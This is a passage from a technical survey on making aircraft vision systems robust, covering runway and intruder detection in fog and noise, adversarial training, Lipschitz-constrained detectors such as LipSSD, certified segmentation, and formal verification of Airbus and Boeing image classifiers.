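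The frequency account is less useful for fixing the problem. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, and its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of the information in natural images. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes robustness to fog, haze and contrast as harder to achieve than robustness to noise.

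This trade-off could harm runway detection more than classification. The object fills most of a CIFAR-10 image, whereas a runway 6 km away is about 7 pixels wide. Its edges are fine detail, so a detector that ignores fine detail may miss the runway even in clear air.

### Detectors under noise and blur

Research on object detectors has mostly measured how much corruptions degrade detection, without testing whether adversarial training helps. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023), for example, applied 19 corruptions and simulated clouds to overhead images and found more missed objects and more false detections. *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (2023) used adversarial contrastive learning, a method related to adversarial training, to try to improve detectors' robustness to corruptions.

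Becktor and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Constrained Neural Networks for Robust Object Detection at Sea*, limited how strongly a ship-borne detector's layers can react to changes in the input, without training it on attacks. Their detector did better than the standard version under moderate noise. According to Lébé and colleagues, the test involved only two object classes and used Gaussian noise and blur. These mainly affect fine detail, where the frequency account predicts a gain, so the test doesn't show how the detector would perform in sea fog. Lébé and colleagues tested their own constrained detector on attacks instead of corruptions, so neither study shows whether one design resists both.

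### Natural degradation in aircraft images

LARD 2.0 contains no bad weather, partly because virtual globes such as Google Earth cannot simulate it, but it can be used to test detectors at unfamiliar viewing angles and distances. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways inside the operational design domain (ODD) and another on Extended ODD runways as well, which go up to twice the normal limits. The first found 57% of the 8,178 Extended ODD runways in the test set, and the second 95%.

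The wider training caused little real loss of accuracy inside the ODD. Its mAP@50 there was 0.870, compared with 0.967 for the narrower training, but that score counts a correct detection just outside the ODD as a false alarm. With such detections accepted, the two detectors reached 0.969 and 0.965.

The best available figures on the change from synthetic to real images come from the federated runway network of Li, Angelov and colleagues. Its clean error was 6.8 percentage points higher on real images than on synthetic ones, more than twice the average rise in error under attack. The real frames may show harder approaches, so the camera may not account for the whole difference. It is also unclear whether adversarial training narrowed the gap, because there is no clean score for an ordinarily trained version.

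Airbus (2026) lists adverse weather among the complications that the second phase of its automated landing research had to address. There appears to be no public test from 2025 or 2026 of a runway detector under graded levels of fog or rain. Bougacha and colleagues plan to create LARD subsets with clouds, bad weather, night scenes and different seasons. Two of their image sources are flight simulators that can render these conditions.

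Smyers and colleagues compared two ordinarily trained intruder detectors on simulated images. One was trained on all the conditions in AVOIDDS, and the other only on fair weather between 08:00 and 15:00 around Palo Alto. They also ran each detector in 8,640 simulated encounters, all of which would end in a near mid-air collision without an avoidance manoeuvre.

| Condition | mAP, all conditions | mAP, fair weather only | Near collisions, all conditions | Near collisions, fair weather only |
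|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.866 | 0.764 | 14.3% | 16.5% |
| Clear sky | 0.856 | 0.687 | 15.8% | 18.8% |
| Stratus cloud | 0.783 | 0.684 | 14.2% | 17.4% |
| 13:00 to 15:00 | 0.878 | 0.831 | 14.4% | 15.3% |
| 15:00 to 17:00 | 0.846 | 0.657 | 14.9% | 18.1% |

The last row comes closest to a low-sun test, since the simulated date is 1 January and some images show dusk. Broader training helped most there. However, the comparison doesn't isolate weather or light, because the fair-weather detector was also trained on about a tenth as many images, all from one region. It did almost as badly under clear skies, which were in its training data, as under stratus.

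The detection score is also a poor guide to safety across cloud types. The broadly trained detector had its lowest mAP in stratus, but its near-collision rate there was about average. The rate was highest in clear skies. Smyers and colleagues suggest that intruder aircraft may blend into the terrain in clear air, or stand out better against pale cloud.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) is the most detailed recent fog test. It added ten levels of simulated fog to the same frames of real video of drones, filmed from the ground. A detector trained on clear video lost 96% of its mAP (averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95) between clear air and the thickest fog, and most of the decline came in the lighter half of the range. The simulated fog is not based on real distances, so its levels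 cannot be converted into metres of visibility. It is also densest at the centre of the image, where the drones usually are because the camera followed them, so the test may exaggerate how quickly detection fails.

### Training on simulated weather

The simpler alternative is to add the expected degradation to the training images. Levy Birkental and colleagues trained a second detector on both clear and foggy frames. Its mAP was up to 0.320 higher in fog, though it still failed in the thickest fog, and its clear-sky score was 9.1% lower. They also summarise a 2024 study by Munir and colleagues, in which training on simulated weather raised a drone detector's mAP in severe rain by 35.4 points.

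On general images, varied but simple changes to the training pictures have usually worked better than adversarial training. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that Yin and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10-C. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of ordinary image transformations. The researchers removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair.

| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast | Average over corruptions |
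|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 67.7 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7 | 92.3 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 82.9 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 82.8 | 72.6 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 78.3 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 86.1 |

Even plain noise can work well with the right settings. Rusak and colleagues added strong Gaussian noise to half of the training images and raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 49.4%, with almost no loss on clean images. Part of the gain came from the noise corruptions in the test, but accuracy on the other corruptions also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%. Augmentations like these need less computation than adversarial training, and adding fog to a clear image doesn't move the runway, so the existing labels remain valid.

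Noise training gives only weak protection against attacks. Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained network was 28.1% accurate under attacks with a budget of about a quarter of a grey level, compared with 18.1% for ordinary training and 58.5% for adversarial training. Adversarial training and data augmentation can work together, though. Kireev and colleagues added their own variant of adversarial training to AugMix, which randomly mixes several image transformations, and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 86.9% to 88.5%.

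### An experiment on runway images

A direct test would compare four versions of the same runway detector, trained normally, on attacks, on simulated weather, and on both. The attack budgets should start at 1 grey level, because accuracy in fog falls quickly as the budget grows, and every version should get the same amount of computation. A fifth version trained on random noise would show whether any gain depends on using attacks.

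LARD 2.0 scenario files store the aircraft's pose and the time of day separately from the image source, which makes matched test images possible. A flight simulator could render each view in clear air, in rain, against a low sun and in fog of known visibility. Blur, compression and sensor noise could be added afterwards. If the simulator supplies the test fog, the training fog should come from another source, such as the formula above with true distances, so that a detector cannot succeed by learning the simulator's style. The final test would use real footage of approaches in poor weather.

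Scoring has to account for runways too faint for any camera to detect. If visibility is 3 km, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, a difference of 100 grey levels shrinks to about a quarter of a grey level at 6 km. Scoring should then count no detection as correct and any box as a false alarm. Results should therefore be split by distance and visibility. They should also include the error in the computed aircraft position as well as mAP.

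Adversarial training would be worth using for bad weather if a network trained on both attacks and weather outperformed one trained on weather alone, both in simulated fog and on real footage. If it helped only with noise and blur, and a network trained on noise performed equally well, the remaining reason to use it would be protection against deliberate attacks.

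## Detectors built with a bounded sensitivity to their input

Engineers can design a network's layers to limit its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Adversarial training and simulated weather change the training images but don't set such a limit. When engineers know the constant for a classifier, they can prove with a single run of the network that no change to the image below a certain size alters the label. Building detectors this way has improved their scores under attack but has not yet produced a proof.

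### From a score margin to a certified radius

A network $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the ℓ2 norm if $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rVert_2 \le L \, \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ and change } \delta$$

In the four-pixel toy detector, the worst change of one grey level per pixel has an ℓ2 size of 2 and moves the total by 4, so the Lipschitz constant is 4/2 = 2. Reducing a total of 3 to zero therefore requires a change with an ℓ2 size of at least 3/2 = 1.5 grey levels.

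With several classes, the proof uses the margin $M$, the gap between the highest score and the next highest. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, showed that the label cannot change as long as

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

Suppose a taxiing classifier with $L = 1$ scores "aircraft" at 2.1, "vehicle" at 1.4 and every other label lower, so the margin is 0.7. The smallest change that ties the top two scores lowers "aircraft" by 0.35 and raises "vehicle" by 0.35, which has an ℓ2 size of √(0.35² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.495. Since $L = 1$, the image must also change by at least 0.495 in ℓ2 size. On a 32 × 32 grey-scale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, that means changing every pixel by almost 4 grey levels. With $L = 10$, the same margin would protect against a change of only 0.4 grey levels per pixel.

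A large margin therefore guarantees little robustness if the network is very sensitive. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, October 2026), a tutorial, gives an example with a small photograph from CIFAR-10. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 but lost all of it within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with $L = 1$ had a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24. Rescaling the scores after training does not help, because it changes $M$ and $L$ by the same factor (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026, *LiST*).

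The certificate guarantees that the label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under known attacks.

### Building the limit into each layer

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is intractable, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound:

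$$\mathrm{Lip}(f_n \circ \cdots \circ f_1) \le \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Lip}(f_i)$$

For ordinary networks, the bound obtained by multiplying the layers' constants is usually far too high. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. In one ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the product was about 40 times the greatest sensitivity they could find.

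The bound is much tighter if every layer preserves distances. Lébé and colleagues used such layers in LipSSD, a detector published in July 2026 and tested on runway images.

**Convolutions.** A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input. Dividing the weights by this value makes the layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its constant is at most 1, but the layer may still shrink other inputs. A pattern that each layer halves has lost 99.9% of its strength after ten layers. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, identified this kind of fading as the reason constrained networks learned poorly. They proposed orthogonal weights, whose singular values all equal 1. A standard way to get them is to repeat the update

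$$M_{t+1} = \tfrac{3}{2} M_t - \tfrac{1}{2} M_t M_t^{\top} M_t$$

which moves a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.

A convolution applies a small kernel of weights at every position in the image. Written as one matrix, the convolution is too large to orthogonalise directly, so Lébé and colleagues reshape the kernel into a small matrix, orthogonalise that, and multiply by a correction factor that makes the whole layer 1-Lipschitz. This does not work for one layer, a dilated convolution, which samples its input at spaced intervals. For that layer, they combine the reshaped kernel with an exactly orthogonal one of a type introduced in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019). The combination relies on a result in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*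 (2025) that chaining two orthogonal convolutions of the same type (row or column) gives another orthogonal convolution.

**Activations.** Most networks use ReLU, which discards information by replacing negative values with zero. Anil and colleagues proved that a 1-Lipschitz network with ReLU cannot represent even the absolute value function. They replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts values within small groups. For example, GroupSort turns (3, −1) into (−1, 3), keeping both values and preserving the ℓ2 norm.

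Pooling layers summarise each small window of values with one number. LipSSD mostly uses the square root of the summed squares, so a window containing 3, 4, 0 and 0 becomes 5. This preserves size only if the windows do not overlap. The original design has one layer with overlapping 3 × 3 windows, which Lébé and colleagues left as ordinary max-pooling. Each value can appear in nine windows, so this layer has a constant of √9 = 3 and triples the bound for everything after it.

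### The temperature setting

A classifier with $L = 1$ can only produce small margins, which affects training. The usual loss, cross-entropy, turns scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. LipSSD multiplies the scores by a temperature $\tau$ first:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\tau}(f(x), y) = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\tau f(x),\, y\big)$$

With two classes and a margin of 0.7, the correct class gets a probability of 0.67 at $\tau = 1$ and above 0.999 at $\tau = 20$. At the higher setting, this example is as good as solved, and training concentrates on images that the network still gets wrong. At the lower setting, training keeps widening margins on easy images, which makes the network more robust but less accurate. (Some papers divide by the temperature instead, which reverses its effect.)

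Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that the default of $\tau = 1$ is partly why these networks have a reputation for poor accuracy. In principle, the constraint need not reduce a classifier's accuracy, because dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same labels. Dividing box coordinates by a constant, however, would put the box in the wrong place, so Lébé and colleagues left the part of LipSSD that predicts boxes unconstrained.

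### Results on runway images

LipSSD is a version of the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD). SSD computes feature maps at six scales. A classification head scores many candidate boxes, and a box head adjusts their coordinates. The detector then drops low-scoring boxes and applies non-maximum suppression, which removes boxes that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one. Lébé and colleagues chose SSD because its convolutions are easy to constrain. They also tested SLipSSD, which scales up the output of each convolution to gain accuracy but has a larger Lipschitz constant, and LipFCOS, a constrained version of the FCOS detector.

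They trained on about 57,000 LARD images at 1024 × 1024 pixels. The clean scores cover all of the roughly 52,000 test images, but the attacked scores cover a random 1,000 because the attacks took so much computation. The attacks had full access to each network and an ℓ2 budget of 1, equivalent to changing every colour value by about a seventh of a grey level. The table gives mAP@50.

| Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack | Fabrication attack | Vanishing attack |
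|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.951 | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.043 | 0.160 |
| SLipSSD | 0.954 | 0.172 | 0.154 | 0.348 | 0.244 |
| LipSSD | 0.948 | 0.224 | 0.203 | 0.458 | 0.477 |
| FCOS | 0.965 | 0.160 | 0.022 | 0.075 | 0.052 |
| LipFCOS | 0.888 | 0.671 | 0.374 | 0.877 | 0.824 |

The classification and box attacks raise the corresponding training losses, the fabrication attack invents runways, and the vanishing attack hides real ones.

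LipSSD gains robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but it still fails often under attack. An attacker would choose the most damaging attack, which reduces LipSSD's score to 0.203 and LipFCOS's to 0.374. LipFCOS is much more robust but loses 0.077 of clean mAP@50, compared with 0.003 for LipSSD. LipFCOS's high score under the vanishing attack suggests that most runways remain visible at an attack budget of 1, so LipSSD probably doesn't fail because the attack erases the runway from the image.

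LipFCOS does worst by far under the box attack. The final layer that predicts its boxes is unconstrained, and most runways are small, so an error of a few pixels can push the IoU below 0.5. On KITTI, a driving dataset with larger objects, the box attack lowered LipFCOS's mAP@50 only from 0.747 to 0.707, and the classification attack lowered it slightly more, to 0.690.

Adversarial changes that make the standard SSD report a false runway are mostly shapeless noise, whereas those that fool LipSSD tend to follow runway-like structures in the image. Lébé and colleagues present this as an illustration from a few examples.

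Training LipSSD takes about twice as long as training SSD. The extra time goes into orthogonalising the weights, which happens once per weight update regardless of batch size. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) found that the constraint made training another network take 2.36 times as long with 30 images per batch, but only 1.09 times as long with 100. According to Lébé and colleagues, the trained detector needs no extra computation in use, because the finished weights go into ordinary convolutions.

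### Everyday photographs and adversarial training

The bounded detectors lost much more accuracy on the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC than on LARD. Clean mAP@50 was 0.787 for SSD, 0.651 for SLipSSD and 0.566 for LipSSD. At a budget of 3, the vanishing attack reduced these scores to 0.022, 0.195 and 0.374. Part of the accuracy loss may occur because an orthogonal backbone cannot start from the ordinary pretrained weights that most detectors use. LARD may also be an easier task, since it has a single class and usually one runway per image.

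Lébé and colleagues also trained SSD and SLipSSD on attacked images, using Zhang and Wang's algorithm with an ℓ2 budget of 1. They then tested all the detectors with a budget of 5. Training included only the classification and box attacks, not DAG, an older published attack.

| Detector on VOC | Clean | Classification | Box | DAG | Fabrication | Vanishing | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
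| SSD | 0.787 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| SLipSSD | 0.651 | 0.027 | 0.072 | 0.007 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.136 |
| SSD, adversarial training | 0.641 | 0.168 | 0.333 | 0.151 | 0.326 | 0.331 | 0.384 |
| SLipSSD, adversarial training | 0.612 | 0.132 | 0.319 | 0.203 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.537 |

Combining the two methods improved the score on all four unseen attacks. The gain was 0.153 for mislabelling but only 0.016 for vanishing, the more relevant attack for a detector with a single runway class. On the attacks used in training, the combination did slightly worse than adversarial training alone.

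Adversarial training was also much more effective than the constraint by itself. The adversarially trained SSD was far more robust to every attack than the plain SLipSSD, with a similar clean score. Lébé and colleagues did not run this comparison on LARD, so it is unclear whether LipSSD would beat an adversarially trained SSD at finding runways.

### What a certified detector would need

LipSSD's layers limit how much the class scores can change when the input changes, but the final output also depends on the box coordinates and on which boxes the detector keeps. LipSSD is therefore not a certified detector, and Lébé and colleagues don't present it as one.

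The unconstrained box head has no useful limit on its sensitivity, so an attack could move the box off the runway while leaving the "runway" score high. Non-maximum suppression can also turn a small change in scores into a large change in output. If two overlapping candidates score 0.81 and 0.80, and only the first fits the runway well, a tiny change could reverse their order, and the detector would then delete the good box and keep the poor one.

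To certify that the detector finds the runway, engineers would need a known Lipschitz constant for the box head too. They could then calculate how far each box can move within the budget and the lowest IoU it can reach. They would also have to prove that:

- at least one runway candidate always stays above the confidence cut-off;
- every candidate that could win the suppression step has an acceptable box; and
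- no background candidate can rise above the cut-off and produce a false runway.

A tightly constrained box head might predict boxes less accurately. Lébé and colleagues say it is an open question whether Lipschitz networks can learn such numerical outputs.

### Certificates for segmentation

The closest certified result is for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel and so needs no bounding boxes or non-maximum suppression. In December 2025, Massena and colleagues published robustness certificates for a constrained version of DeepLabV3, a common segmentation network.

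Each pixel has its own margin, so the classifier formula gives it a radius $R$. Applying the formula to every pixel separately would be too pessimistic, because the attacker has to share one budget among all of them. Changing several labels at once costs at least the sum of their squared radii. With the radii sorted from smallest to largest, the number of pixels that an attack can change is at most the largest $n$ for which

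$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_{(k)}^2 \le \varepsilon^2$$

With a budget of 0.1, four pixels with radii of 0.04, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09 are each vulnerable individually. The squares of the first three radii add up to 0.0090, which is within the squared budget of 0.0100, but the fourth would bring the total to 0.0171, so at most three labels can change. Pixels that the network already labels wrongly have a radius of zero and count as lost from the start.

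Massena and colleagues tested this method on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, at 1024 × 1024 pixels. They compared the method with SegCertify, which applies randomized smoothing to segmentation.

| ℓ2 budget | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 81.80% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 83.13% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 77.34% | about 0.1 s |
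| 0.17 | SegCertify | 84.84% | 63.3 s |

The Lipschitz certificates are slightly weaker but about 600 times faster to compute, which makes them practical for live video. They are also deterministic, whereas SegCertify allowed a 0.1% chance of error.

Pixel accuracy mostly reflects large areas such as roads and buildings. For the "person" class, the guaranteed IoU was 47.4% with no attack, 31.8% at a budget of 0.01 and 3.8% at 0.1. A distant runway also covers a small part of the image, so its guaranteed IoU would probably fall in a similar way. Even the budget of 0.1 is only a tenth of the one used to attack LipSSD. A landing system would also need to turn the labelled pixels into runway corners, and the certificate does not cover that step.

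The certificates are probably also conservative. They assume that an attacker can produce any combination of score changes within the limit, although many combinations may not correspond to a real image. On a dataset of pet photographs, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack widened as the allowed perturbation grew.

### Limits on scale

Attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, which rules out a straightforward certificate for designs such as the vision transformer in the federated runway study. Researchers have designed bounded substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

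Larger networks help. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained an attention-free 1-Lipschitz network with about two billion weights, whereas most earlier systems had 32 million or fewer. On ImageNet, one version reached a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. Another, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% and 22.4%. An ordinary ResNet-50, with far fewer weights, classifies about 75% of clean ImageNet images correctly.

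More training data also improves certified accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 study in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

Software errors can also make a certificate invalid. In *Orthogonium*, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) tested published building blocks for these networks and found an activation with a constant of √2 instead of 1. Ten such layers could make a network 32 times as sensitive as its stated bound allows. Brau and colleagues warn that power iteration, a common way to estimate a layer's largest singular value, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the estimate of $L$ too low and the certified radius too large. They also describe flaws in a published certifier that made a model appear robust on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius where attacks succeeded. Rounding can also break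 the guarantee, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic but the software rounds its numbers.

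## Exhaustive proofs about classifiers of runway objects

A Lipschitz certificate depends on a network built from special layers. A verifier can instead check whether an ordinarily trained classifier gives any image in a given set a different label. The set contains too many images to test one by one, so the verifier calculates bounds on the network's output for the whole set at once. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, it splits the problem into smaller cases.

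### Interval bounds

Consider a network with two input pixels, two hidden neurons and one output. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the two pixels, each between −1 and 1 grey level. The network computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad m = 4h_1 - 4h_2 + 1$$

where $m$ is the margin between the correct label and its rival. The label cannot change if $m$ always stays above zero.

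Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on each unit, layer by layer. Since $a+b$ lies between −2 and 2, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2. Since $a+b-1$ lies between −3 and 1, $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The lowest margin these ranges allow is −3, at $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$. Because this bound is negative, the intervals do not certify the label.

The actual margin never drops below 1. The first neuron outputs 0 only if $a+b$ is zero or less, and the second outputs 1 only if $a+b$ equals 2, so no image produces both values. Interval arithmetic misses this because it tracks each neuron's range separately and ignores that both neurons depend on the same pixels. In a deep network, each layer combines ranges that are already too wide, so the bounds get looser with every layer.

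### Linear bounds and splitting into cases

CROWN, a method of linear bound propagation, limits each neuron with two straight-line functions of the pixels instead of two constants. For a ReLU whose input could be negative or positive, the upper line joins the two ends of its graph. The lower line passes through zero with any slope from 0 to 1. In the example, a lower slope of ¼ gives

$$h_1 \ge \frac{a+b}{4}, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{a+b+2}{4}, \qquad m \ge (a+b) - (a+b+2) + 1 = -1$$

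The pixel terms cancel, which improves the bound from −3 to −1. A slope of 0 would give −3 again. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a refinement called α-CROWN, which uses gradient ascent to find slopes that give tighter bounds.

A bound of −1 is still too weak, so the verifier splits the problem in two:

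- If $a+b \le 0$, both neurons output 0 and the margin is exactly 1.
- If $a+b \ge 0$, the first neuron outputs exactly $a+b$. The input to the second now lies between −1 and 1, so its upper line tightens to $(a+b)/2$. The margin is then at least $2(a+b)+1$, which is never below 1.

The two cases cover every allowed image, so the proof is complete. This method is called branch and bound. On a real network, the verifier keeps splitting any case that the bounds don't settle, and the fastest tools process many cases at once on a graphics card.

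Marabou, the verifier that Elboher and colleagues used on the Airbus taxiing classifier, treats the same search as a logic problem, an approach called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solving. It describes the network with linear equations and an either/or condition for each ReLU, which is either off or passing its input through. It adds the condition that the label changes, then searches for values that satisfy all these conditions. If one side of an either/or condition leads to a contradiction, Marabou backtracks and tries the other. NeuralSAT, a similar tool, also records the cause of each contradiction so that it can skip combinations that would fail for the same reason.

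### Possible answers and their cost

A query ends with a counterexample (an allowed image that the classifier labels differently), a proof that none exists, or a timeout, which is not evidence either way.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given unlimited time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. CROWN without splitting is sound, but the bound of −1 showed that it is incomplete.

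The amount of computation depends mainly on how many neurons could be either on or off for inputs in the set. Each can double the number of cases, so 20 such neurons allow about a million cases and 100 allow about 10³⁰. Good bounds settle many of these cases at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network.

A larger budget leaves more neurons undecided. If each pixel in the example could change by only half a grey level, the second neuron would always be off, and intervals alone would be enough to prove that the margin is at least 1. Larger images have a similar effect, because a neuron that sums more changing pixels has a wider range of possible inputs. A convolutional network also has more neurons on a larger image.

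### Encoding brightness and contrast

Airbus collected the images for its taxiing classifier by recording video on 400 flights over two years. Engineers cut 224 × 224 pixel crops, each centred on one object, and shrank them to 32 × 32. The network, which Airbus does not intend for operational use, has about 8,000 ReLU neurons. Elboher and colleagues tried to verify its answer for each of the 1,145 test images it labelled correctly.

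Marabou accepts a separate range for each input, which suits noise, where every pixel can change independently. To handle brightness, Elboher and colleagues added a new layer in front of the network. It has one input for each original pixel $x'_i$ and one extra input $b$ for the brightness shift, and it passes on

$$x_i = x'_i + b, \qquad |b| \le \beta$$

Fixing the pixels and letting $b$ vary tests brightness alone. Letting each pixel vary as well tests brightness and noise together.

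For contrast, the new layer has a single input $c$, which scales every pixel's distance from a fixed mean $\mu$ of about 66 grey levels:

$$x_i = \mu + c\,(x'_i - \mu), \qquad |c-1| \le \gamma$$

At $c = 0.9$, a pixel at 200 grey levels moves to about 187. Because $c$ multiplies the pixel value and verifiers typically handle only linear operations, either $c$ or the pixel value has to stay fixed. The researchers fixed the pixels and built a separate network for every image, so they could not test contrast and noise together.

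### Saving queries with monotonicity

The study covered five noise budgets and six brightness budgets, which gives 30 combinations per image. Many of the results follow from others, because a counterexample at one budget remains a counterexample at any larger budget, and a proof at one budget also covers every smaller one. The boundary between proofs and counterexamples is therefore a staircase on a grid of noise against brightness, and the verifier only needs to check the combinations along it.

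The search starts with the largest noise budget and no brightness shift. If Marabou finds a counterexample, the algorithm fills in the same answer for every larger brightness shift at that noise level, then moves to the next lower noise level. If Marabou finds a proof, the algorithm marks every smaller noise level at that brightness as proved, then moves to the next larger brightness shift. For a grid with $m$ values on each side, this takes a number of queries proportional to $m$ instead of $m^2$. Timeouts reduce the saving because the algorithm can't use them to fill in other grid points.

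Marabou ran 13,231 queries about noise and brightness, and the algorithm deduced the other 59% of the answers. For contrast, a binary search over the nine budgets took 3,915 queries, or about 3.4 per image, which is 62% fewer than testing all nine budgets for each image.

Each query could still take up to 6.25 hours, and each image up to 80 hours in total. For noise alone, proofs took 315 seconds on average at a budget of 12.75 grey levels and 1,887 seconds at 25.5, although only ten images needed a proof run at the higher budget. Finding a counterexample took about 51 seconds at either budget.

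### Results for the Airbus classifier

The table shows the percentage of images for which Elboher and colleagues obtained a proof, with budgets converted to grey levels. It covers the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within the overall time limit.

| Noise budget | No brightness shift | 25.5 | 51 | 76.5 | 102 | 127.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 92.3 | 90.1 | 87.3 |
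| 12.75 | 22.2 | 18.3 | 13.3 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| 25.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 38.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 51 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The contrast results cover all 1,145 images.

| Contrast change up to | Images with a proof |
|---|---|
| 10% | 96.3% |
| 20% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 88.1% |
| 40% | 82.3% |
| 50% | 73.2% |
| 60% | 59.4% |
| 70% | 42.7% |
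| 80% | 26.8% |
| 90% | 21.0% |

The classifier tolerates large changes in brightness and moderate changes in contrast, but most images have no proof of robustness once noise reaches 12.75 grey levels. At this noise level, with no brightness shift, the study's appendix lists 235 proofs (21.4%, slightly below the percentage in the table) and 325 counterexamples. The other 537 images, almost half, have neither, so they may or may not be vulnerable. Fewer images are undecided at 25.5 grey levels, where there are 829 counterexamples and 14 proofs.

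Certified accuracy over all 1,342 test images is 80.0% for brightness shifts of up to 25.5 grey levels but only 17.5% for noise of up to 12.75 grey levels.

The largest brightness budgets are less impressive than they look because the brightness formula has no upper limit on pixel values. A shift of 127.5 moves a pixel from 200 to 327.5, whereas an 8-bit camera would cap it at 255. The proofs therefore cover some impossible images and miss the washed-out ones that a camera would produce.

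### Why noise is so much harder

Much of the gap between noise and brightness comes from the shape of the two sets of images. A brightness shift has one adjustable number, so its images form a line. Noise on a 32 × 32 image has 1,024, one per pixel. The brightness line is one diagonal through the middle of the noise set, and an attacker who adds noise can also move in every other direction within that set.

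The four-pixel toy detector is an extreme case. A brightness shift of any size cancels out in its total, but one grey level of noise is enough to make it miss the runway.

A rough estimate for 32 × 32 pixels treats the margin as a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights of equal size and random sign. The worst noise pushes all 1,024 terms in the harmful direction. Under a brightness shift, most terms cancel, typically leaving the equivalent of √1,024 = 32. Such noise is then about 32 times as damaging per grey level, so 12.75 grey levels of it would match a brightness shift of about 408, more than the whole pixel range. The real classifier is not linear, but some gap of this kind is likely in any image network.

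A finer set of noise budgets would have been more informative, because the smallest one tested, 12.75 grey levels, is larger than the 8 that Zhang and Wang used to attack object detectors. By the same rough estimate, the largest brightness shift corresponds to only about 4 grey levels of noise.

Elboher and colleagues find the results somewhat reassuring because lighting is hard to predict, while engineers can partly reduce camera noise. However, the proofs cover worst-case noise, and random sensor noise very rarely lines up with the worst direction for the network. A counterexample therefore shows that an attacker could change the label, but not that ordinary camera noise is likely to.

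### Boeing's higher-resolution classifier

In 2021, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues attempted similar proofs on much larger images in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*. They analysed a Boeing classifier that takes 255 × 255 colour images and has about 100,000 neurons. It was trained to recognise vehicles and people, and it reports anything else, such as an aeroplane, as a novel object. Boeing set its confidence thresholds to balance a 20% false alarm rate against a 30% overall error rate, so the classifier was far from finished.

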